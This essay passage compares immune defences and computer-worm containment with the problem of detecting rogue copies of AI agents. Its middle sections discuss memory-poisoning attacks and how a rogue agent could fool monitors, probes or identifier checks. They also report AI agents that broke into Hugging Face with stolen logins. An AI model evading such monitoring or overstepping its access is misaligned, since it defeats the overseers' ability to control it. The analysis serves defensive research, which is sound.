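| Foreign, harmless, no microbial patterns | Response | No response | No response |
| Foreign, harmless, with microbial patterns | Response | Response | No response |
| Foreign, dangerous, no microbial patterns | Response | No response | Response |
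| Foreign, dangerous, with microbial patterns | Response | Response | Response |

The danger model has problems of its own. Matzinger attributed the rejection of transplants to damage from surgery, but grafting a patient's own skin also causes damage, and the body accepts the graft. She also argued that the body ignores tumours because they are healthy, growing cells, but researchers later found that it destroys many of them. Pradeu and Cooper add that the immune system itself causes much of the damage seen in infections, so damage can't always be what started the response. Their most serious objection is that "danger" is too flexible. If any immune response counts as proof of danger, no experiment could refute the theory.

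None of the three theories covers every case, but each describes something the body does. Defenders of computers can likewise look for foreign code, known patterns of attack, or damage. A rogue copy of a trusted AI model is much harder to recognize as foreign, as cancer is in the body.

### Cancer, and cancers that spread

A cancer cell comes from the patient's own body and has nearly the same DNA as the healthy cells around it. But mutations often change some of its proteins, and T cells can recognize fragments of the altered proteins. Many tumours escape T cells by displaying less MHC, the molecules that present these fragments. Natural killer cells, another type of white blood cell, partly compensate by attacking cells that display too little MHC.

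An ordinary cancer dies with its host, but a few cancers spread as living cells from one animal to another. *The ecology and evolution of wildlife cancers* lists nine: one in dogs, two in Tasmanian devils and six in shellfish. The dog tumour spreads mainly through mating, and all its cells descend from a single dog that lived thousands of years ago. These cancers are the closest biological parallel to a hostile copy of a trusted AI, because cells that came from a healthy body now copy themselves and move between hosts.

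A new host should reject such a cell as it would a transplant. Most dogs eventually do. According to Siddle and Kaufman (2014), in *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours*, the dog tumour grows for a while before the immune system controls or clears it. The first devil tumour, noticed in 1996, spreads through bites and kills nearly every animal it infects, most within a year. It has reduced the devil population by 77%, according to *Applied ecoimmunology*.

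The first devil tumour probably avoids immune attack because its cells display very little MHC. Researchers initially suspected that devils were so closely related that their immune systems could not tell one devil's cells from another's, but *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* points out that devils reject skin grafts from other devils. The dog tumour also displays little MHC, and when researchers restored MHC to cells of either tumour, the immune system could respond to them. The second devil tumour, discovered in 2014, does display MHC, so it must avoid attack in some other way.

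### A thymus for computers

In 1994 a group of computer scientists and an immunologist tried to give computers a version of self/non-self recognition. *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues) describes a program that copied the thymus's negative selection. The program split a file into short strings of ones and zeros, generated random strings, and discarded any that matched part of the file. It kept the rest as detectors. If a detector later matched something in the file, the file must have changed.

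Two strings counted as a match if they agreed in enough consecutive positions. Suppose a file consists of the strings 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and two consecutive positions are enough. The random string 1100 matches 0000 in the last two positions, so the program discards it. The string 1101 matches none of the four, so it becomes a detector. If a virus then changes 0000 to 1100, the detector matches the new string in the first three positions and raises an alarm.

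Longer strings need a stricter rule. Forrest and colleagues mostly used strings of 32 digits and required two strings to agree at eight consecutive positions, which random strings do about 5% of the time. The chance that 46 detectors all miss a random change is then 0.95^46, or about 9%. In tests on a file of 128 strings, the detectors missed about 16% of changes. But each computer would generate its own detectors, so a virus that got past one computer would face different detectors on the next. Its chance of getting past five in a row would be about one in 10,000. In tests with a real virus called Timid, which added about 300 bytes to a program, ten detectors caught it in all 100 trials.

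Generating the detectors took a lot of computation. For a file of eight strings, the program had to try about 69 random strings to find 46 detectors. For 128 strings, which is only half a kilobyte of data, it had to try about 35,000, and the number grew exponentially with the size of the file. The program also couldn't detect deletions, and it was suitable only for files that seldom changed.

Forrest and her co-authors also pointed out that a virus could escape if someone built it entirely from pieces of the protected file. They thought this would be hard to do, and suggested cutting up the file differently on each computer to make it harder. D'haeseleer, in *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection Theory*, later proved that many matching rules leave "holes", foreign strings that no valid detector can match. (No method avoids errors altogether, because no program can correctly identify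 every possible virus.)

The method did worse on network traffic, which is much larger and changes constantly. *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System* (Kim and Bentley) found that it scaled badly and recommended using it only to filter out bad detectors. *A Comparative Study of Real-Valued Negative Selection to Statistical Anomaly Detection Techniques* (Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, 2005) found that a version of the method detected fewer attacks than ordinary statistical techniques. *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?* (Stibor, Mohr and colleagues, 2005) found that such a version needed examples of attacks as well as of normal behaviour to classify accurately. That removed much of the method's appeal, since its inventors had hoped to catch attacks that nobody had seen before.

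Researchers had more success recognizing programs by their behaviour. *Challenges in cybersecurity* (Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues) describes a 1996 system that learned how programs normally behaved on a computer and responded when one did something unfamiliar. It did not need a list of known attacks, but it could give a false alarm when a legitimate program did something new.

### The same weights, loyal or rogue

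An AI model's weights normally stay the same while the model is running, so it is easy to check whether an intruder has altered them. A defender can do this without random detectors by calculating the file's hash, a short code that will almost certainly be different if even one digit of the file changes, and comparing it with the developer's published value.

It would not catch a rogue copy with the original weights. Forrest and her co-authors worried about a virus made from pieces of the protected file, and this copy is the whole protected file. Cancer cells usually carry mutations that T cells have some chance of recognizing, but the rogue copy might differ from a loyal one only in its instructions or in its memory, the notes it has saved while working.

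The difference between a rogue copy and a normal one could be very small. *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack in which three planted memory records were enough to control which tools an agent chose, with a success rate above 70%. It argues that even a fully aligned agent remains vulnerable to this kind of attack. The body's own cells also differ in state while sharing DNA, as a liver cell and a nerve cell do, but they tend to stay in those states for life, while an agent's state can change after it reads one document.

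Defenders would therefore have to judge the copy by its actions, which is difficult because the same action can be legitimate in one task and rogue in another. In OpenAI's hacking tests, for example, hacking was the task, so an alarm for hacking would have gone off constantly before any agent touched Hugging Face.

Matzinger's approach would be to look for damage. This worked faster than watching the agents in that case, since Hugging Face locked them out six days before OpenAI noticed what they had done. But damage is a late warning, and useless if the first damage is catastrophic. A copy that spent months collecting passwords might do no visible damage until it used them.

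### Ten rogue agents in a million

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when rogue agents are rare. Suppose a million agents are running, ten of them are rogue, and a detector catches 99% of the rogue agents but wrongly flags 0.1% of the loyal ones. It will flag about 10 rogue agents and 1,000 loyal ones, so a flagged agent has only about a 1% chance of being rogue.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged agents. If a person could check each one in 20 minutes, checking them all would take about 340 hours, or a week's work for eight or nine people. A company running a million agents could easily afford that, as long as it didn't have to repeat the work every day. But automatically shutting down 1,000 innocent agents could be dangerous if some of them were helping to run hospitals. Schrom and colleagues describe the same trade-off in existing defences.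 People usually prefer a spam filter that lets some junk through to one that hides real messages, while the manager of a server with secret files may accept delays for legitimate users to keep every intruder out.

If many agents go rogue together, a larger share of the agents flagged will be rogue. With 700 rogue agents among 50,000, the same detector would flag about 693 of them and only 49 innocent agents. A mass outbreak like the attack on Hugging Face should therefore be much easier to recognize than a few rogue copies acting alone.

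A second test can also remove most of the false alarms. If another detector is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, a defender who acts only when both raise an alarm will flag about 10 rogue agents and one innocent one. Similarly, a T cell must receive a second signal before it attacks. Schrom and colleagues suggest having several detectors vote, each with a different sensitivity. But the benefit depends on the detectors' mistakes being independent. The same behaviour might fool two detectors built from the same AI model, and a rogue agent that knew how they worked would try to fool both.

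### Tools that no body has

Defenders of computers also have tools that evolution never produced, such as the cryptographic signature. A developer could sign the approved weights and instructions, and the computer running a copy could use a key stored in its hardware to prove that it had loaded exactly those. Cells have no comparable way to prove which genes they are using. Shen and colleagues include such a hardware check in their design. They say it would stop an attacker from replacing an agent with an impostor, but acknowledge that it would not directly stop an attack on the agent's reasoning. Memory is the hardest part to sign in advance, because a useful agent keeps adding to it.

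Another tool is the agent identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, much as each aircraft has a registration. Anyone dealing with the agent could use the identifier to look up information such as the agent's safety certificates and whom to contact to have it shut down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and other colleagues, also discussed linking an agent's identity to a person or company that would be legally responsible for it.

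A rogue copy would have no reason to carry an honest identifier. Identifiers would therefore help mainly if banks, cloud companies and other services refused to deal with agents that had none, as natural killer cells attack cells that display too little MHC. A rogue copy might then steal another agent's identifier, just as OpenAI's agents used stolen login details, or pretend to be a human customer. Services could stop copies from posing as humans by requiring everyone to prove their identity, but people who value their privacy would have good reason to object. Identifiers would still be useful when a loyal agent turned rogue, because its victims would know whom to contact.

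The third tool is access to a model's internals. Developers can record a model's activations, the numbers it calculates on its way to an answer. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) describes probing, which means training a small program to predict something from those activations. A probe trained on examples of honest and deceptive answers might detect deception that isn't apparent from what the model writes. Probing could also distinguish two copies with the same weights, since different instructions produce different activations.

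Probes are not yet reliable enough to settle the question. Reis and La Cava note that probes may fail in situations unlike their training examples, and that methods of this kind mostly detect concepts researchers already know to look for. A single artificial neuron can also help represent several unrelated concepts. If developers use the same method both to train a model and to test it, the model may learn to pass the test without becoming safer. Reis and La Cava therefore recommend keeping some detection methods out of training.

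Inspecting a model's activations also requires access to the computers running it. A developer has that access on its own computers, but a bank dealing with an agent over the internet doesn't, and nobody does if the rogue copy is running on hardware it controls.

### Have AI immune systems been tested?

Shen and colleagues want to build several of these defences into each agent. Their design has six layers, from hardware identity at the bottom to a network in which agents share protection against new attacks. A protective measure, which they call a vaccine, might be a rule that blocks a suspicious tool or a small adjustment to the model's activations that steers it away from harmful reasoning. An agent that detected an attack would propose a vaccine, test it and pass it on to the others.

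The test imitates the thymus by applying the vaccine to a collection of harmless behaviour and rejecting the vaccine if it blocks too much of that behaviour. Shen and colleagues suggest a limit of between 1% and 5%, which would be far too loose if it applied to every step of an agent's work. If 1% of harmless steps were blocked at random, an agent would have a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task without interruption, and if 5% were blocked, it would have a 0.6% chance.

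Shen and colleagues say they have not yet tested the system in large-scale experiments. They have not measured how often it would block harmless actions, how quickly it would respond or how long attackers would need to get around it. The principles that Reis and La Cava draw from immunology and computer security are also far from a working defence. Forrest and her co-authors did test their much simpler program on a real virus.

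Some parts have been partly tested, such as the monitors Anthropic tried on its Mythos 5 incident, but Mythos 5 was not trying to evade them. A harder test would hide a few copies with rogue instructions among thousands of loyal copies of the same model, tell the rogue ones to avoid detection, and count misses and false alarms.

Sharing vaccines would also need testing, because it could spread an attack as easily as a defence. Shen and colleagues want each vaccine to carry a signature from a verified agent, but they recognize that agents could distribute malicious vaccines. If a verified agent had gone rogue, its signature would still be valid.

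## How do immune systems keep up with mutating pathogens?

The body can recognize a microbe's descendants only until they have changed too much. A bacterium that divides every half hour goes through 48 generations in a day. HIV is slower, at roughly 140 generations a year, but that is still about 3,900 in one human generation of about 28 years. Humans evolve far too slowly to keep up, so the body relies on immune cells that evolve within a single infection.

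### Evolution inside a lymph node

B cells are white blood cells that make antibodies, proteins that stick to microbes and either block them or mark them for destruction. B cells build their receptors at random, as T cells do, so a few will probably fit a new microbe, at least loosely. Those few start to multiply. At three divisions a day, one cell could have about two million descendants after a week if none died.

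Some descendants of the activated B cells enter germinal centres, temporary structures in the lymph nodes and spleen. There an enzyme randomly mutates their antibody genes, a process called somatic hypermutation. The cells then compete for pieces of the microbe and for signals from helper T cells. Those that bind the microbe best tend to get the signals and divide and mutate again, while most of the others die. Over several weeks, the antibodies come to bind the microbe much more tightly.

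Most of the mutations are useless or harmful. *Optimality of Mutation and Selection in Germinal Centers* uses estimates that about 50% have no effect, 30% kill the cell and 20% change how well the antibody binds, often for the worse. A B cell that makes a good antibody could therefore ruin it by continuing to mutate as it multiplies.

In *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting*, Pae, Schwan and colleagues (2025) found that mice largely avoid this. Sometimes the descendants of one successful B cell take over a whole germinal centre within days. If each division carried the usual one-in-three chance of a mutation in the part of the gene the researchers studied, only about 18 of 1,024 cells (under 2%) would still have the original version after ten divisions. In 12 such takeovers, however, an average of 32% of the cells still had it. When the researchers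 forced B cells to divide rapidly, mutation stopped for about two days and then resumed. The cells had skipped the resting phase in which they normally mutate.

Selection can act only on mutations that occur. *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape*, another mouse experiment, found that germinal centres mostly failed to use mutations that would have greatly improved binding but that hypermutation rarely produced.

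After the infection, some B and T cells survive as memory cells, and other cells keep making antibodies. Memory can last a lifetime. In 2008, researchers reported that survivors of the 1918 influenza pandemic still had B cells that could make antibodies against that virus.

### Hours, weeks and days

The innate response begins within minutes to hours. It slows most microbes and kills many of them, but it improves little from one infection to the next.

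The first adaptive response takes much longer, because very few T and B cells recognize any particular microbe, and those few must meet it and multiply. Killer T cells usually reach large numbers after one to two weeks. Useful amounts of antibody appear at about the same time, and the quality of the antibodies keeps improving for weeks. A person meeting a microbe for the first time therefore depends on the innate response for the first several days.

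When the body encounters a pathogen a second time, antibodies may already be in the blood. Memory cells, which are more numerous and already selected to recognize it, respond within a few days. Many repeat infections end before the person notices them.

### Comparing mutation rates

Antibody genes mutate faster than HIV and influenza do through the viruses' own copying errors. The HIV rate below comes from Cuevas, Geller and colleagues (2015), *Extremely High Mutation Rate of HIV-1 In Vivo*, and the influenza rate from Pauly, Procario and Lauring (2017), *A novel twelve class fluctuation test reveals higher than expected mutation rates*. The antibody rate is the one Pae and colleagues use. It is about a million times the rate in other genes, according to *Secondary mechanisms of diversification in the human antibody repertoire*.

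| Genes | New mutations per base | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| HIV, in cell culture | About 1 in 30,000 | Round of copying |
| HIV, in patients' blood plasma | About 1 in 11,000 | Infected cell |
| Influenza A | 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 5,600 | Strand copied |
| Antibody genes | About 1 in 1,000 | Cell division |
| Other human genes | About 1 in a billion | Cell division |

Small differences in the table mean little because the units differ. The influenza rate is well above older estimates, which ranged from about 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 370,000. Many older methods missed harmful mutations or looked at only a few sites. Pauly and colleagues avoided these problems by giving the virus broken versions of a gene for a fluorescent protein. Each version needed one particular mutation before the infected cell would glow, and together they covered all 12 ways one base can replace another.

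At the new rate, each new copy of the influenza genome carries two or three new mutations on average. They can fall anywhere, including in genes the virus needs to survive. Hypermutation is safer for the body because it concentrates on about 700 bases of antibody gene, and the body can do without the B cells it ruins.

Human cells can also defend themselves by mutating a virus's genes. When Cuevas and colleagues examined HIV's DNA inside the blood cells of 11 patients, they found a mutation about every 250 bases, which is 44 times the rate in plasma and higher even than the rate in antibody genes. The patients' enzymes had caused 98% of these mutations, and most of the badly damaged viruses apparently never left the cell. In patients whose disease progressed quickly, HIV's mutation rate was less than half that in the others. But these patients also had more viruses with light damage, so a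 weak attack by the enzymes may give HIV useful variety. Both findings are tentative because the study included only 11 patients.

### How often each HIV mutation arises

An untreated patient produces so much HIV that every possible single mutation arises many times a day. Perelson, Neumann and colleagues (1996), in *HIV-1 Dynamics in Vivo*, measured this production by giving five patients ritonavir, a drug that makes newly produced virus particles (virions) non-infectious. They took frequent blood samples for a week and used the fall in virus levels to calculate how fast the body cleared virions. Virus levels had been roughly steady before treatment, so production must have equalled clearance. Production averaged 10.3 billion virions a day and ranged from 0.4 billion to 32.1 billion across the patients.

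Perelson and colleagues used a mutation rate of 3.4 × 10^-5 per base per round of copying. The number of virions a day with a new mutation at any given base is then

10.3 × 10^9 × 3.4 × 10^-5 ≈ 350,000.

A base can change into any of three others. If all three changes are equally likely, each specific change appears in about 117,000 new virions a day. Even in the patient who produced the least virus, each appears in about 4,500 a day.

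These events are not all separate, because HIV makes most of its copying errors when it enters a cell, and virions from the same cell share them. If each infected cell releases 10,000 virions, each specific change arises separately about 12 times a day. That is still often enough for HIV to escape a drug when a single change is sufficient, and drugs given alone did fail. Bacteria become resistant to single antibiotics in much the same way.

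The virus is far less likely to gain several changes at once. By the same arithmetic, about one virion a day would gain two specified changes in a single round of copying, and about one every 180 years would gain three. This is the main reason doctors treat HIV with several drugs at the same time. If they added the drugs one by one, the virus could accumulate the changes gradually.

The natural immune response also attacks several parts of a virus at once, but HIV usually overcomes it in the end, by damaging the immune system as well as by mutating. As *Mathematical Analysis of Viral Replication Dynamics and Antiviral Treatment Strategies* explains, the response first reduces the virus to a fairly constant level, which can last for years. During that time, the patient slowly loses CD4 T cells, the helper cells that HIV infects and that direct much of the response. Without treatment, AIDS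 follows within 2 to 15 years of infection.

### Influenza and COVID-19

Influenza also produces many mutants. *Triple Combination Antiviral Drug (TCAD) Composed of Amantadine, Oseltamivir, and Ribavirin* estimates that one infection yields about 500 billion virions. At the rate Pauly and colleagues measured, each specific mutation would appear in tens of millions of them, though many virions can't infect anything. Yet most people recover within a week or two, because other antibodies and T cells can still attack a mutant that evades one antibody, and the mutant has little time to spread through the body.

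Immune escape is a change in a pathogen that stops existing immunity from recognizing it. Influenza is better at escaping immunity over several years, as it passes between people who have some immunity. The most important changes affect hemagglutinin, the surface protein that the virus uses to attach to cells. The gradual accumulation of these changes is called antigenic drift.

*Mapping the Antigenic and Genetic Evolution of Influenza Virus* (Smith, 2004) measured this drift in 273 H3N2 influenza samples collected between 1968 and 2003. The researchers tested how far they could dilute serum containing antibodies from infected ferrets before it stopped blocking each virus. They then drew a map in which one unit of distance stood for a twofold dilution.

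The viruses formed clusters, each dominant for 3.3 years on average. Neighbouring clusters were about 4.5 units apart, so serum against one had to be roughly 23 times as concentrated to block the next. Vaccine makers normally update the vaccine when the difference reaches two units. The genes changed fairly steadily, but immunity to the virus dropped in jumps. Changing one amino acid, a building block of proteins, typically moved the virus only 0.37 units, but one change at position 145 moved it about four units, enough to make an old vaccine a poor match.

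The drift has continued. *A sequence-based machine learning model for predicting antigenic distance* identifies 11 more H3N2 clusters between 2003 and 2022, though it predicted the distances from gene sequences rather than measuring them all with serum. Other kinds of influenza drift more slowly, according to *Integrating influenza antigenic dynamics with molecular evolution*.

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, made a larger jump in late 2021 with the Omicron variant, which had more than 30 changes in its spike protein, the main target of the vaccines. In South Africa, Sandile Cele and colleagues found that blood plasma from people vaccinated with Pfizer's vaccine neutralized Omicron about 22 times less well than it neutralized the earlier virus. In England, Nick Andrews and colleagues estimated that two doses reduced symptomatic Omicron infections by only about 9% after 25 weeks.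 After a booster, protection rose to 67% but soon began to fade.

Protection against severe disease held up much better. Two vaccine doses reduced hospital admissions in South Africa by about 70% during the Omicron wave, compared with 93% before it. T cells probably explain part of this. Roughly 70% to 80% of the T cell response to the original spike protein also worked against Omicron, because T cells recognize many short fragments of the protein, most of which had not changed.

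### Protection across a population

Populations have defences that no individual has, such as the variety of their MHC molecules. Researchers have catalogued more than 20,000 variants of the human genes for these molecules, and different variants display different protein fragments to T cells. A virus that evolves to evade one person's T cells may therefore be recognised by the next person's. HIV sometimes loses an escape mutation after moving to someone with different MHC genes, presumably because the mutation weakened the virus and no longer helped it evade T cells.

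Another is herd immunity, in which immune people protect others by failing to pass the infection on. R0 is a pathogen's reproduction number when nobody is immune. If a share *p* of the population is immune and people mix at random, the reproduction number falls to R0 × (1 − *p*), which is below 1 when

*p* > 1 − 1/R0.

Measles typically has an R0 of 15, so about 93% of people must be immune to stop it from spreading. The original strain of SARS-CoV-2 had an R0 of around 3, which puts the threshold at 67%. Real populations don't mix at random, so measles can still break out in a town with few vaccinated children even when the national immunity rate is above the threshold.

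Immune escape can make herd immunity impossible. If a vaccine prevents only a share *E* of infections, the share of people who need it rises to (1 − 1/R0)/*E*. For an R0 of 3 and a vaccine that prevents 60% of infections, 111% of the population would need it. The vaccine may still save many lives, but it can't stop the virus from circulating.

Vaccines create immune memory without the danger of a first infection, so the body can respond quickly the first time it meets the pathogen. They also let defenders spread immunity faster than the disease does. But vaccine makers need months to update them. Regulators approved the first vaccines adapted to Omicron in August 2022, about nine months after scientists identified the variant, and by then newer versions of Omicron had replaced the original.

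A high mutation rate doesn't guarantee that a pathogen will escape immunity. Measles is also an RNA virus that copies its genes without correcting errors, yet a vaccine derived from a virus isolated in 1954 still works. Measles probably can't change the parts that antibodies recognize without losing much of its ability to enter cells.

### Why a virus may become milder

A pathogen that kills its host quickly may have little time to spread. In 1982 Roy Anderson and Robert May expressed this as

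R0 = β*N* / (α + *b* + *v*),

where β measures how easily the infection passes between hosts, *N* is the number of hosts that could catch it, α is the rate at which it kills them, *b* is their death rate from other causes and *v* is their recovery rate. If α could fall with no effect on β or *v*, evolution would favour a harmless pathogen. Anderson and May argued that these quantities are often linked. A strain that multiplies slowly may kill fewer hosts but give the immune system time to clear it sooner, so a strain of intermediate virulence (the harm it does to its host) can spread best.

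Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits. The original strain killed an estimated 99.8% of infected rabbits, usually in less than two weeks. According to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, slightly milder strains became dominant within two years, even though people were still releasing the original. Rabbits infected with the milder strains lived longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus from the rabbits' skin and carry it to others.

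Suppose an infected rabbit infects another every four days. A strain that kills its host after eight days causes two new infections, and so does a very mild strain that the rabbit clears after eight days. A strain that keeps the rabbit alive and infectious for 20 days causes five.

The myxoma example is only weak evidence that diseases become mild. The strains that took over still killed 90% to 99% of rabbits, and many later strains killed 70% to 95%. The rabbits were also evolving resistance, which probably favoured more virulent viruses again, as *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* explains.

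The cause of the trade-off is uncertain too. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* points out that Anderson and May assumed all strains passed between rabbits equally easily and differed only in how long infections lasted. Eduardo Massad used other data, in which the more virulent strains generally spread more easily, and also found that an intermediate strain did best. Because the theory gives the same result under both assumptions, that result doesn't show which mechanism was at work in the wild. The theory also applies poorly to a disease such as COVID-19, in which most transmission happens well before anyone dies.

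A defence that reduces harm without reducing transmission can help a more dangerous attacker survive. In 2015 Andrew Read and colleagues tested this with the vaccine for Marek's disease, a viral infection of chickens. The vaccine keeps birds alive but doesn't stop them from spreading the virus. The deadliest strains killed unvaccinated birds before they could spread much virus, whereas vaccinated birds survived and infected others. The vaccinated chickens were still much better off than the unvaccinated ones.

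### When frogs met a new fungus

Bodies and populations need time to adapt, and some hosts die out first. The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin through which amphibians absorb water and salts. Severe infections upset their salt balance until the heart stops. According to *Major Emerging Fungal Diseases of Reptiles and Amphibians*, the fungus's most damaging lineage may have come from East Asia, and the trade in live animals probably spread it. The fungus has infected more than 1,375 species.

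In Queensland, Australia, at least 14 frog species disappeared or declined severely from 1979 onwards, according to *Endemic Infection of the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus in a Frog Community Post-Decline*. They lived along undisturbed rainforest streams, so habitat loss is an unlikely explanation. Researchers were already monitoring frogs at El Copé in Panama when the chytrid fungus arrived there in 2004, and they recorded mass deaths within months.

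In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in *Science* that the disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, including 90 presumed extinct. Max Lambert and colleagues replied that the data and methods were inadequate to link so many declines to the fungus. Scheele's group answered that its critics had considered too narrow a range of evidence. For many species, nobody had tested the frogs before they vanished, so researchers had to infer the cause from the time and place of the decline and the fate of similar species.

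*Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* (Heard, Smith and Ripp, 2011) had already reported this problem among threatened and extinct species that the international Red List described as at risk from the disease. Scientists had confirmed that the fungus caused illness in only 14% of them. Missing tests don't show that the fungus was harmless, and closely studied cases leave little doubt that it can destroy whole populations, but the totals of 501 and 90 are much less certain.

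Many of the frogs had never been exposed to this fungus, which also releases substances that impair the white blood cells of the adaptive response. The trade-off between virulence and transmission gave them little protection either. A pathogen with only one host species tends to die out as that species becomes rare, but chytrid can persist in hardier species, such as the American bullfrog, and keep infecting the last members of a vulnerable species.

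Some populations have begun to recover. In Panama, Jamie Voyles and colleagues reported in 2018 that several frog species had become more common again, although the fungus was as virulent as before. The frogs' defenses seem to have improved, since skin secretions collected after the outbreak inhibited the fungus better than those collected before it. Scheele's group saw signs of recovery in only 12% of the species that had declined.

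## How have computer worms and botnets been contained?

Computer worms fall between living pathogens and rogue AI. A worm copies itself exactly and can spread worldwide in minutes, but it can't think and does only what its author programmed it to do. A defence that stops one copy therefore usually stops them all until a person writes a new version.

### Code Red and Slammer

On July 19, 2001, a worm called Code Red began spreading among computers running Microsoft's web server software, through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. Each infected server picked internet addresses at random and tried to break into the computers it found there. Moore, Shannon and claffy report in *Code-Red* that the worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. They put the cost, including later strains, at over $2.6 billion. At its peak, the worm infected more than 2,000 new computers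 a minute, according to CAIDA (2001), an internet research group that tracked it.

A version released six days earlier had reached few machines, because a mistake in its random number generator made every copy try the same addresses. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the growth of the corrected version with an equation from epidemiology:

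da/dt = K × a × (1 − a).

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable servers that the worm has infected, and *K* is the number of others that each infected server finds per hour at the start. Growth slows as *a* approaches 1, because more attempts hit already infected servers. A *K* of 1.8 fitted the data well, which implies a doubling time of about 23 minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives it as 37 minutes.

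Code Red stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to. But some infected computers had the wrong time and kept it alive until August 1, when its code allowed it to spread again. This time *K* was only about 0.7, which suggests that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in less than two weeks.

Slammer, which appeared on January 25, 2003, and attacked Microsoft's database software, spread much faster than Code Red. Code Red had to wait for each target to answer, but Slammer was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data, which an infected computer could send without waiting for a reply. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected computers initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm slowed as its own traffic clogged the networks, but it still infected over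 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all.

Slammer's author had not programmed it to do damage, but its traffic alone knocked out cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights. Many network operators blocked that traffic within an hour, which was fast for a human response. Moore and colleagues point out that this relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected nearly every computer it could. A patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for about six months before the worm appeared.

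### How fast a quarantine must work

If people are too slow, an automatic defence might still be fast enough. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues worked out what such a defence would need. They simulated a worm like Code Red among 360,000 vulnerable computers, running each simulation at least 100 times. They counted a defence as fully effective if, in 95% of runs, the worm infected no more than 1% of those computers within 24 hours.

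They compared two methods. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from computers that defenders know to be infected. Content filtering blocks any traffic that contains a recognizable piece of the worm's code, whichever computer sends it.

Blacklisting was effective only if it blocked each infected computer within 20 minutes. In the simulation, an infected computer tried ten addresses a second out of about 4.3 billion (2^32), so the average time it needed to find a vulnerable computer was

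2^32 / (10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,193 seconds,

or about 20 minutes. If the defence blocks it sooner than that, the reproduction number is below 1 and the outbreak dies out.

Content filtering could take up to two hours, because defenders have to recognize the worm only once and the same filter then stops every copy. With blacklisting, they have to find each infected computer separately, as police have to catch each thief. But filtering works this well only if the copies are alike. Moore and colleagues note that a worm that kept changing its code could, at the extreme, require a new filter for every infected computer, which would make filtering no better than blacklisting.

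Faster worms leave less time to respond. To keep infections to 10% against a worm that tried 100 addresses a second, blacklisting had to take effect within three minutes, or filtering within 18. At 1,000 addresses a second, filtering had to take effect within two minutes. The Slammer worm averaged about 4,000 addresses a second early in its spread.

These times all assume that every network takes part. When only some did, the result depended on which ones. The Code Red-like worm still infected over a quarter of the vulnerable computers within a day when three quarters of customer networks had filters, but less than 5% when the filters were at the 40 largest internet providers, which also carry other networks' traffic. A worm that tried 100 addresses a second still infected at least 18% with filters at the 100 largest providers, however quickly they reacted, because it spread along the few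 routes they did not cover.

### Why no virus detector is perfect

A filter is useful only if something can recognize the malicious program. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can recognize every virus without error. He defined a virus as a program that copies itself, possibly in altered form, into other programs.

No virus detector can be perfect, because an attacker can write a program that runs the detector on itself and then does the opposite of what the result implies. The program infects other programs if the detector labels it harmless and infects nothing if the detector labels it a virus, so the label is wrong in both cases.

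Despite the proof, a detector can give the right answer nearly all of the time, as Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. Cohen also noted that for any particular virus there is a detector that can catch it, and for any particular detector there is a virus that can evade it. He therefore thought that viruses and defences might coexist in a shifting balance, which he compared to biological evolution.

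Even imperfect antivirus software can end an outbreak. If each infected computer would otherwise infect three others, and the software blocks 70% of those infections, the reproduction number falls from 3 to 0.9. This is harder with a new virus, because its author can test it against popular antivirus products before releasing it. Those products may then miss it on nearly every computer until their makers send out an update.

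### Why large worms became rare

Large worms became rare over the next few years, although nobody built a quarantine system across the whole internet. One reason was that worms could reach fewer computers. In August 2004 Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that switched on a firewall by default. The firewall dropped incoming connections that the computer had not requested, so a worm trying random addresses got no answer. Home routers gave many households similar protection.

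Automatic updates helped too. Code Red and Slammer both used flaws that already had patches, but somebody had to install each patch by hand, and thousands of servers still lacked the Code Red patch six weeks after the outbreak. Once computers installed updates by themselves, a worm's author had much less time to exploit a flaw between its announcement and its repair.

Memory protection made the flaws harder to exploit. Both worms sent a program more data than it had reserved space for. The excess overwrote nearby memory, and the computer ran part of the data as instructions. Later versions of Windows could refuse to run instructions from areas meant for data. They also loaded programs at unpredictable places in memory, so an attack would often crash the program instead of taking it over.

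These measures reduced the damage a fast worm could do, but they didn't create herd immunity. A person with measles is infectious for about a week and then recovers, whereas a computer infected with Slammer kept trying addresses until somebody stopped it. At 4,000 addresses a second, it could try about 14 million in an hour. Even if owners disconnected infected computers after an hour, the reproduction number would fall below 1 only if fewer than 300 vulnerable computers remained on the internet.

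Attackers' motives also changed. As far as anyone knows, Slammer earned its author nothing. By the mid-2000s criminals were making money from hijacked computers, by sending spam from them or renting them out, and did not want the owners to notice. A worm that shuts down cash machines draws attention to the flaw it uses, and owners soon fix it. Staniford and colleagues had warned that a slow worm hidden in normal traffic could take over more than ten million computers. All these changes came within a few years of one another, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

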